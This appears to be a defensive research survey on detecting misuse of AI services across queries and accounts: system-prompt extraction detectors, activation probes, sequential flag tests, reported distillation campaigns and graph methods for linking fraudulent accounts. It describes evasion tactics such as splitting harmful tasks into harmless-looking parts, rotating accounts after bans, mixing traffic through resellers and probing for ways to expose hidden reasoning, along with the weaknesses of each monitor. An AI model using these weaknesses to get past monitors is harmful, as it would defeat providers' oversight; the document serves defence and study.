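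The table shows how much the later steps added when Nayan and colleagues mixed attack queries with WildChat conversations.

| Steps used | Attack queries caught | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 69% | 18.3% |
| Text classifier, clusters and outlier test | 100% | 6.7% |
| All five | 100% | 3.2% |

In further tests with four kinds of attack and five sets of ordinary queries, AdvGuard caught 91 to 100 per cent of attack queries and flagged at most 3.4 per cent of ordinary ones. The biggest improvement was against LeakAgent, an automated attacker. Two existing detectors that judge queries individually caught about 35 and 72 per cent of its queries, while AdvGuard caught at least 94 per cent.

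Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard against two automated attackers that could adapt to the model's responses. The attackers recovered the exact system prompt in 73 to 95 per cent of cases without a defence, depending on the attacker and the model, and in at most 1 per cent with AdvGuard. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

AdvGuard would probably perform worse in real use than in these tests. In the tests with single queries, the ordinary traffic consisted of shuffled mathematics problems, film reviews and other material from public data sets. The queries in a real person's session are more closely related, so they form larger clusters. The WildChat test is more realistic in this respect, and AdvGuard made more mistakes on it than on many of the shuffled sets. At a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent, the average ChatGPT user, who sends 26 messages a week, would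 have nearly one message a week flagged by mistake.

AdvGuard also must rely on its text classifier until about 30 related queries have arrived, which is more than many jailbreak searches need. It does not cover attacks that use several accounts, and Nayan and colleagues expect it to be less sensitive to attackers who vary their style widely. They think the same approach could help detect jailbreak searches and model extraction, but they tested it only on attempts to recover system prompts.

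### Cheap monitors for every query

A provider can also use classifier flags to find a search, but it needs a monitor that can check all of its traffic. A second language model does this accurately but is expensive. If it is about as capable as the model it protects, it could double the cost of every query.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that requires less computation, which Google DeepMind has used in Gemini. When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model calculates them anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

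The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations xⱼ by a set of learned weights w and averages the result over the prompt's n tokens:

score = (1/n)·Σ w·xⱼ

This works poorly on long prompts because a harmful sentence barely changes the average. When Kramár and colleagues placed requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts containing large amounts of computer code, the simple probe missed 99 per cent of them. The version they selected for further tests calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3 per cent.

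They then combined the probe with a language model. The system lets a query through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise leaves the decision to the language model. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash consulted the language model on about 8 per cent of queries. It cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though that difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The saving is larger than the 8 per cent figure would suggest, presumably because the system consulted the language model more often about short prompts, which cost less to check.

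"Errors" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary query counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The individual rates vary much more than this average.

| Type of query | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short requests for help with attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
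| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | Missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised within a story | Missed | 42% | 21% |

Innocent security questions set off far more false alarms than coding requests because they closely resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a similar arrangement, in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate model. Because a flag from the light classifier leads to another check rather than a refusal, the provider can make that classifier more sensitive. The provider can also keep the flags as evidence about an account, even when no single flag would justify action.

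### Adding up the flags

If a provider reviews every account that collects, say, ten flags, heavy users are more likely to be reviewed simply because they send more queries. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary users' queries and 5 per cent of a prober's. A business that sends 100,000 ordinary queries will collect about 100 flags, reaching the limit after about 10,000 queries, while a prober who sends 150 queries will collect seven or eight and avoid review.

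The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also takes account of queries that the classifier doesn't flag. Each account starts with a score of zero. After every query, the provider adds the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is for a prober than for an ordinary user:

flagged: ln(0.05/0.001) = ln 50 ≈ +3.9

not flagged: ln(0.95/0.999) ≈ −0.05

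A flag therefore counts about as much as 78 unflagged queries. If the provider wants at most one in a million ordinary accounts to ever set off the alarm, it can set the threshold at ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

To see why this works, consider the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. It starts at 1, and each query multiplies it by 50 or by 0.95/0.999. For an ordinary user, the average multiplier is

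0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × (0.95/0.999) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.

The average ratio across ordinary accounts therefore stays at 1 however many queries they send, even if the provider stops updating an account once its ratio reaches a million. At most one ordinary account in a million can reach that ratio, because if more did, those accounts alone would push the average above 1.

A prober's score rises by an average of

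0.05 × 3.91 − 0.95 × 0.0503 ≈ 0.148

per query, so it takes about 13.8/0.148, or 93 queries, to reach the threshold. The true average is a little over 100, because the score rises in jumps of 3.9 and usually overshoots. An ordinary user's score falls by an average of about 0.046 per query.

| Account | Queries | Expected flags | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prober | 93 | 5 | +13.8 |
| Ordinary user | 1,000 | 1 | −46 |
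| Ordinary business | 100,000 | 100 | −4,633 |

The business has by far the most flags but the lowest score. The test needs only one number per account, so a provider could run it without keeping any text, even for customers with zero data retention.

Closing accounts after a set number of flagged queries would also make a long search much more expensive. If Anthropic had flagged 5 per cent of AISI's 660,000 queries and closed each account at the threshold, the search would have needed roughly 6,500 accounts, and more if the share flagged had been higher. The price of obtaining those accounts would then matter much more than the $330 that the queries cost.

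A very low score delays detection if somebody steals the account. A thief who took over the business's account could send about 31,000 probing queries before the score rose from −4,633 to the threshold. The provider can prevent this by never letting a score fall below zero, a method known as CUSUM. But then every account keeps getting new chances to set off a false alarm, so the one-in-a-million limit no longer covers its whole lifetime. Instead, false alarms on an account are at least a million queries apart on average.

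An API customer that sends ten queries a second would send a million in a little over a day, so this change again somewhat disadvantages heavy users. Raising the threshold to 20.7 increases the minimum average to a billion queries, but the provider would then need about 140 queries instead of 93 to catch a prober.

The test also wrongly assumes that all ordinary users have the same flag rate and that flags are independent. If the classifier flagged 2 per cent of a toxicologist's queries, their score would reach 13.8 after about 480 queries. Flags also cluster, because follow-ups to a flagged question may be flagged too, and four flags in a row are enough to reach the threshold. A provider could reduce these mistakes by counting only one flag per conversation and estimating separate flag rates for different kinds of customer.

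If an account's flag rate is below about 1.3 per cent, its score will usually fall, even if that rate is 12 times the ordinary one. To catch such accounts, the provider could run a second test that assumes a lower flag rate for probers, though that test would take longer to reach a decision.

With better classifiers, the alarm comes after far fewer queries. Suppose that an ordinary user has the 0.7 per cent false-alarm rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on coding requests, and that an attacker sends only attacks hidden in stories, of which their probe caught about 58 per cent. The same calculation gives an alarm after six or seven queries. The score of someone who asks only innocent security questions would still fall on average, even though the false-alarm rate on those questions is 6.7 per cent. A probe that misses two attacks in five can therefore work well against someone who keeps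 trying, unless they find and keep using a wording that it misses.

### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

Some people avoid refusals by asking for the parts of something harmful separately and putting the answers together. Brown and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

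To measure how well this works, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and well-guarded models refused. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 correctly answered 1 per cent of the biology questions when asked directly and 19 per cent under the best jailbreak method. When an automated attacker split the questions into parts, the share rose to between 45 and 51 per cent. Against less guarded models, splitting the questions often worked no better than a jailbreak.

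Providers can catch some split tasks by looking at the whole conversation. People who tested Anthropic's earlier classifiers found they could hide a harmful request by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This helps less if the person asks for each part in a separate conversation.

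Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector could connect prompts from one user's separate sessions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for checking prompts, scored 0.60 on individual parts of split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples from the test raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

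They next gave a detector a user's most recent prompts, up to about 100. This worked when half of the prompts were harmful but failed when the user sent many harmless ones in between, because these pushed the harmful prompts out of the record. So they kept the 30 prompts that Llama Guard had scored as most harmful, however old they were, and asked a language model to judge them together.

| Model making the decision | AUC for one prompt | AUC for a user's 30 most suspicious prompts |
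|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model benefited much more from seeing the prompts together, but the false-positive rate still rose significantly when attackers mixed in enough harmless prompts.

The comparison was hard for the detectors in one respect, because the harmless prompts came from splitting up less dangerous questions on the same subjects. The detectors had to distinguish one set of biology questions from another, while most ordinary traffic looks nothing like either set.

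In another respect, the test was too easy. Each simulated user had sent at most 400 prompts. If a business sent 100,000 prompts and a classifier flagged 0.1 per cent of them, the 100 or so flagged prompts would more than fill the 30 places in the record. The language model would then receive only the business's 30 most suspicious prompts. Giving the model the account's total number of prompts might help, but Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

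Later systems also judge sequences of messages. Nayan and colleagues describe TRACE, which follows a conversation as it develops and decides whether to answer, answer with caution or decline. To detect a task split across conversations, however, the provider still has to know which conversations belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues assumed the provider could trace each query to the user who sent it. If a person sends each part of a task from a different account, and the detector keeps a separate record for each account, each record will contain only one harmless-looking part.

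## How actors have spread queries across accounts

Most public information about how actors spread queries across accounts comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and nearly all of it concerns distillation. The accused are mostly Chinese companies that develop competing models. In an early case from autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and the two companies blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

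### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The letter's figures are in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026).

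Two more disclosures followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described distillation by seven Chinese companies, including the four Anthropic had already accused. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The OpenAI figures below come from The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

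In the table, "queries" covers exchanges, requests and prompts, and "accounts" includes OpenAI's "users". The last column is calculated from the published totals and assumes every account was active throughout the period.

| Who reports, and when | Who is accused | Period | Queries | Accounts | Queries per account per day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million (over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million) | About 24,000 | Unknown |
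| Google, February 2026 | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 | Not given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 26 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Not given for the whole period | Unknown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
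| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot, all activity | May to July | Over 23 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot, relay only | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ten days in June | 770,609 through one extraction system | 273 | About 280 |
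| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

OpenAI also found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July. Zhipu's total for the same ten days was over 3 million exchanges. If all of those came from the 273 accounts, each account would have averaged about 1,100 a day instead of 280.

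Campaigns differ in size almost as much as ordinary accounts do. Alibaba was responsible for about four-fifths of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to named companies in September, though the figures cover different periods. Adding up the accounts used in each campaign would be misleading, because some belonged to resellers with several customers. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

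### Two totals for Alibaba

Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place over 45 days, nine in April and 36 in the May to July period covered by the 151 million total. The larger total therefore excludes the April exchanges. If the traffic was even over the 45 days, about 23 million exchanges are in both totals.

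The campaign appears to have grown after the letter. The letter's total of 28.8 million exchanges averages about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those took place in May and early June, 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. However, Anthropic may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter, in which case the growth was smaller.

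The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter refers to nearly 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The second pool may have been much larger, or the letter's total may include many accounts that lasted only a few days.

### Comparing the accounts with ordinary ones

The letter's figures average 26 queries per account per day, against 860 on the busiest day. Part of that gap is probably because accounts were replaced. Each account sent about 1,150 queries in total, which is 26 a day if every account lasted the full 45 days, but about 165 a day if each lasted a week before Anthropic banned it. Most of the other daily averages in the table are probably too low for the same reason.

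Averages also hide differences within a campaign. In February, Anthropic said Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account. That leaves about 13 million exchanges for the roughly 23,000 accounts attributed to DeepSeek and MiniMax, or about 570 each. The 3,500 accounts used on Alibaba's busiest day may have sent similar numbers of queries, or a few hundred accounts may have sent most of the queries. A per-account limit on volume would work much better in the second case.

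Several of these averages are close to ordinary use. The average ChatGPT user sent nearly four messages a day in July 2025, and the average Copilot user generated about 34 queries a day in June 2026. OpenAI's 4,000 users averaged two extraction attempts a day, though they may have sent other requests that OpenAI didn't include. Moonshot's relay averaged about six queries per account, and Xiaomi's campaign about 13. A limit of 20 queries a day would have interrupted the average Copilot user but not the average account in any of the three campaigns.

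The relay carried only part of Moonshot's traffic. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges between May and July average about 250,000 a day, over eight times the relay's daily traffic. If the same 5,380 accounts had carried all of them, each would have averaged about 46 exchanges a day, which is still unremarkable for a programmer with a coding agent.

A volume limit was more likely to work against Alibaba and Zhipu. On the busiest day, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 25 times as many queries as a Copilot user. If Anthropic had capped accounts at 100 queries a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many queries as it did. But a cap that low would also stop many businesses. In the earlier log-normal example, where the median account sends 10 queries a day, 1.3 per cent of accounts send more than 860. On a service with ten million accounts, an alarm set at that level would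 flag about 130,000 innocent accounts to find Alibaba's 3,500.

Anthropic's published rate limits are far too high to obstruct a campaign, since even the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 would let an account send 860 queries in 13 seconds. The $500 monthly spending cap might be more of an obstacle, because it would cover 860 queries a day for a month only if they cost less than two cents each on average. A campaign could get around that cap by using more accounts or by stealing the credentials of customers with higher caps.

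In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing an account's volume with what the provider knows about the account. They suggest monitoring customers' usage relative to their subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A new personal account that sent 860 queries on its first day might well stand out by these measures, but one that sent two would not.

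### How campaigns continue after bans

Banning accounts has stopped these campaigns only briefly. Just Security, a law and policy publication, writes that after Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, other accounts replaced them within hours. Alibaba moved its traffic to its second pool soon after Anthropic closed the first. Such fast replacement suggests that the actor, or a reseller it pays, had spare accounts ready.

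In November, OpenAI said that it had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and that the pace had increased significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. A small number of actors could be running these accounts. If ten actors each ran 1,000 accounts and replaced them every week, OpenAI would have to act against 10,000 accounts a week.

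Even 10,000 accounts would equal only about one in 70,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025. At that base rate, the detector in the earlier example would have a precision of about 1.4 per cent instead of 9. The comparison is rough because some of the accounts were probably on the API rather than ChatGPT. OpenAI's count may also include mistakes. A user called Yobelock complained in *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, of being banned after running more than 100 automated tests of a copywriting tool, though the claim is unverified.

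Some of the traffic comes from resellers with many customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so companies there often use proxy services, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". In February, Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The number of accounts in a campaign may therefore depend as much on how a reseller operates as on an actor's efforts to stay below a limit. Anthropic thought DeepSeek had spread its traffic partly for speed and reliability.

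Mixing a campaign's queries with other customers' traffic makes statistical detection slower. Suppose again that ordinary users ask for written-out reasoning in 10 per cent of queries and a campaign does so in 20 per cent. If half of an account's traffic comes from unrelated customers, the account's overall share is 15 per cent. The difference from normal use is then half as large, so it takes about four times as many queries to rule out chance with the same confidence.

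By September, Anthropic was describing campaigns that used queries from ordinary people. It said that Moonshot had forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, shown them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions and later sent them through Claude to produce training data. The subjects and wording of such queries can look normal because they come from real users, although instructions added by the company may still reveal the campaign.

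Proxies also serve customers who aren't copying a model. Anthropic found an app studio that used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. This was more than five times the daily traffic of Moonshot's relay. The studio also rotated its access through resellers. Thousands of short-lived accounts therefore suggest somebody is evading controls, but don't show what the queries are for.

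Actors also use several routes to the same model. Moonshot's earlier campaign used different types of accounts and access routes, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise the accounts as one operation. The US agencies describe software that automatically reroutes requests when a provider blocks one route. If a different company logs each route, the provider that blocked one may mistake the drop in traffic for success.

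Some companies also divide the work between providers. Anthropic says Zhipu used another US company's model to solve cybersecurity problems and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each provider would have seen only its part of the work. Zhipu had tried to use Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards, before switching to these two models.

Campaigns can also move to new models quickly. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider could look for groups of accounts that switch together, but many ordinary developers also try a new model on release day. A provider that had studied MiniMax's use of the old model would need to recognise the same behaviour on the new one before MiniMax had copied much from it.

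### How reliable the figures are

The companies that publish these figures sell the models they say others copied. Anthropic's letter also asked Congress to penalise Chinese companies that distil US models, make it harder for them to get advanced chips, and help US developers share information about threats, all of which would help Anthropic against its competitors. None of this shows that its counts are wrong, but outsiders can't check them without its logs. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026) included the caveat "if confirmed" when it compared Alibaba's campaign with earlier ones.

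The attribution can be wrong even if the count is right. Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, using technical and account data. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind everything it observed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded. Requests of this kind also don't always come from somebody trying to copy a model. In early July, independent researchers tested a related method on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models and reported the flaw to the companies.

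Several accusers name the same companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026, and the US agencies name six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These accusations support each other, but they aren't fully independent. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation attempts. The agencies may also have drawn on the companies' evidence.

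The agencies' advisory describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It puts the scale at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures but much less precise.

The dates in one passage also conflict. It says DeepSeek copied from US models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies must either mean later versions of R1 or V3 or have mixed up several campaigns.

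The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had no comment when Bloomberg asked about the June letter, according to Eastland. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at the time that his company couldn't yet tell whether Moonshot had copied its models too. The US agencies later said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot's denial was only about how it made K3, so it doesn't settle whether the company used the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI later described.

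How much the accused companies gained is also uncertain. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the exchanges to train three generations of Qwen, and that in its own research, distillation using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected significantly improved models. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how many were good enough to train on, or how well Qwen would have performed without them.

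OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study of how much hidden reasoning adds when one model is trained on another's outputs. OpenAI trained some copies of a model on another model's exact reasoning, and identical copies on what users normally see, including summaries of that reasoning. The copies trained on exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, they stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and with less computation the other copies did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). This casts some doubt on the extra value of hidden reasoning, but not on distillation itself, since both groups learned from another model's outputs.

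The table includes only campaigns that providers noticed and chose to disclose. Campaigns that sent few queries from each account, or sent them through several providers, were probably harder to notice, so the published averages may be higher than is typical. Some copying never appears in a provider's logs as a campaign. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. In that case, the logs would contain only the original users' queries, and those users may not have known that anyone was recording them.

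### The thin evidence on jailbreak searches

Providers have published very little about people who search for jailbreaks from many accounts. The UK AI Security Institute ran its long search from accounts that were exempt from bans, so the search doesn't show how many accounts an outsider would have used.

In the closest case in Anthropic's September report, a company looked for ways past Anthropic's protections against distillation. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts sent the test requests. A single account sending them all would have thousands of failures on its record, while 5,000 accounts would average two or three each.

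OpenAI's July case also involved attempts to get past a safeguard, and its users averaged only four requests each over the two days. In the sequential test described earlier, four flags in a row are just enough to trigger the alarm, so a detector that judged each account separately would have had to flag all four requests to catch an average user.

Anthropic's cases of biological misuse mostly involve people hiding who or where they are. One researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using older and weaker models where Anthropic's biological safeguards didn't block the work. Another account was a relay that exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In both cases, the number of messages is a poor measure of how many times anyone tried to get past a refusal.

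In another case, a platform for life scientists used other companies' models for questions that Claude was likely to refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, the operator regained access within days. Sending questions to other models can reduce the number of refusals in Claude's logs, so Anthropic might see fewer flags from the platform's users even though they are asking the same questions as before and still getting answers.

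## Linking accounts that belong to one actor

When a campaign spreads its queries over thousands of accounts, each account provides little evidence of the campaign. Users in OpenAI's July case averaged four extraction requests each. But people who open, pay for and run accounts in bulk tend to reuse cards, servers and prompts. A provider can treat its accounts as a graph, with each account as a node and an edge between any two that share something, such as a card. A heavier edge means stronger evidence that one actor runs both accounts.

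### Weighing what two accounts share

A shared attribute is strong evidence if one actor's accounts often share it and unrelated accounts rarely do. Let m be the chance that two accounts of the same actor share it, and u the chance that two unrelated accounts do. The weight is

w = ln(m/u),

and the weights of independent attributes add up.

For example, a service might have ten million accounts and an m of 0.5 for every attribute. If 20,000 accounts use one university's network, an unrelated account has a 1 in 500 chance of being on it, so the weight is ln(0.5/0.002), or 5.5. If one account in 100 has the same card as an unrelated account, such as a relative's, the chance of a match with any particular unrelated account is one in a billion, and the weight is 20.0. If 1,000 accounts signed up in the same hour, the weight is 8.5. If 100 accounts use the same prompt template, it is 10.8.

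Almost all pairs of accounts are unrelated, so linking two accounts requires strong evidence. If an average account shares its actor with one other account, the odds that a random pair belongs to the same actor are about one to ten million. The weights must therefore add up to ln 10,000,000, or 16.1, before a shared actor becomes more likely than not.

Now consider six accounts, A to F, of which A, D, E and F use the university network.

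| Pair | What they share | Total weight | Chance of one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Card | 20.0 | 98% |
| B and C | Sign-up hour, template | 19.3 | 96% |
| E and F | University network, sign-up hour | 14.0 | 11% |
| Other pairs among A, D, E and F | University network | 5.5 | 1 in 40,000 |

If the provider joins only the pairs above 16.1, it gets one group, A, B and C, even though A and C share nothing directly. If it joined every pair that shared anything, all six accounts would end up together. (Treating differences as evidence too would subtract 0.7 for each attribute a pair doesn't share, which wouldn't change the result.)

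Adding the weights is valid only when the attributes are independent. E and F may be students whose lecturer had the whole class sign up together. If the lecturer also gave the class a prompt to try, the total weight for E and F would rise to 24.9, and the formula would give odds of about 6,000 to one that they were the same person.

### Finding groups

A, B and C form a connected component, meaning a path of edges connects any two of them. Components are quick to compute even in huge graphs, but one false edge can merge two unrelated groups. If 49 edges join 50 accounts in a chain, and each edge is 98 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent.

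Another approach is to look for groups with many edges among their members, so that no single edge matters much. *No Place to Hide* (2018), which looks for fraudulent accounts through the information they share, measures a group's density as

(sum of edge weights + sum of the accounts' individual scores) ÷ number of accounts.

Without individual scores, A, B and C have a density of 13.1. But the 20,000 accounts on the university network are all linked to each other, so their density would be about 55,000, even though each edge has a weight of only 5.5. A provider that didn't first drop or discount weak edges would mostly find groups of accounts that share a university network.

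### Methods from social networks

Much of the published work on these graphs comes from social networks, where sellers of fake likes and followers also run accounts in bulk. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a four-step system that Facebook ran to find accounts that repeatedly act together.

1. The system records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as an internet address or the page that the account liked.
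2. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen close together, for example within an hour.
3. For each pair of accounts, the system divides the number of matched actions by the total number of distinct actions, counting each match once. This is called the Jaccard similarity.
4. It keeps the pairs above a threshold and finds the connected components.

If one account logs in 10 times from an address, another logs in 12 times, and 8 of those log-ins match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57.

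In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99 per cent of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's other detectors had missed at least 70 per cent of the accounts in each part of the service. The checks didn't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. Part of its precision came from discarding groups of fewer than 200 accounts, a minimum that the 273 accounts Anthropic attributed to Zhipu would only just have met.

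Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits attackers even if they have unlimited accounts, because accounts that act on the same object must avoid matching too often. They prove that the number of accounts per object cannot exceed the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period. With their example settings of one-hour windows and a one-week period, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is no limit in practice. They argue more convincingly that spreading the work out costs attackers money, because attackers have a limited number of machines and their customers set deadlines.

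*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines suspicious groups more strictly. At least n users must have liked the same m pages, and all their likes for any one page must fall within a window of fixed length. For example, with n = 50, m = 10 and a two-hour window, the system would look for at least 50 users who liked the same ten pages, with a separate two-hour window for each page. A looser version accepts users who match on only a set share of the pages. Finding these groups exactly is computationally infeasible in a large graph, so CopyCatch starts with a guess and alternately adjusts the timing of the windows and the choice of pages to cover more users.

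Facebook ran CopyCatch on a graph of more than a billion users. Beutel and colleagues describe it as rate limiting for groups, because it restricts how often many accounts can act together even if each one stays within its own limit. It assumes that a user likes a page only once, and Cao and colleagues point out that the computation it needs grows exponentially when users repeat an action. A model provider could avoid that growth by recording only an account's first use of each template.

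Both systems can miss a group that hides among normal activity. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, presents Fraudar, which is designed to resist this. Fraudar starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose removal leaves the highest density. It then returns the densest group produced at any step. Edges to popular accounts count for less, which helps with the university problem. A fraudster who also follows celebrities adds edges outside the group but doesn't make the group less dense.

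On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion edges, Fraudar found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-buying services. It works less well when fraudsters spread out their activity. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo with three million fake followers, whose accounts had only about 3.3 of every million possible edges between them, close to the density of ordinary users.

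Companies still use dense-group searches against fraud. *Dupin* (2025) describes work with Grab, a Southeast Asian payment and food delivery company that needs answers within seconds from graphs with billions of edges. AI providers have disclosed less. Anthropic says it has tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but its announcement doesn't describe the algorithm or give an error rate.

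The methods would also need changes. A like involves a page, but a query has no such object, so the provider would have to use something like an address or a template. SynchroTrap's similarity score would also be unreliable for an account that sends only four requests, because it has few actions to match.

### Matching templates across accounts

An actor can use a new card and address for every account and still send prompts from the same software. To find those prompts, a provider needs a fast way to search for nearly identical texts. One such method is MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages.

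1. Split each prompt into every run of five consecutive words.
2. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with 100 different hash functions, so that 100 numbers represent the prompt.

For each function, the chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals J, the Jaccard similarity of their runs. This is because any of the runs in the two prompts is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the numbers agree only if both prompts contain that run. The provider can then divide the 100 numbers into 20 bands of five and look for prompts that agree on at least one whole band. The chance of finding a pair is

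1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰.

Suppose a template has 200 fixed words followed by 50 that change. Two prompts made from it share 196 of their 296 distinct runs, so J is 0.66 and the chance of finding the pair is 93 per cent. For two prompts with a J of 0.1, the chance is about 0.02 per cent. The provider looks up each band in an index, so it doesn't have to compare every prompt with every other.

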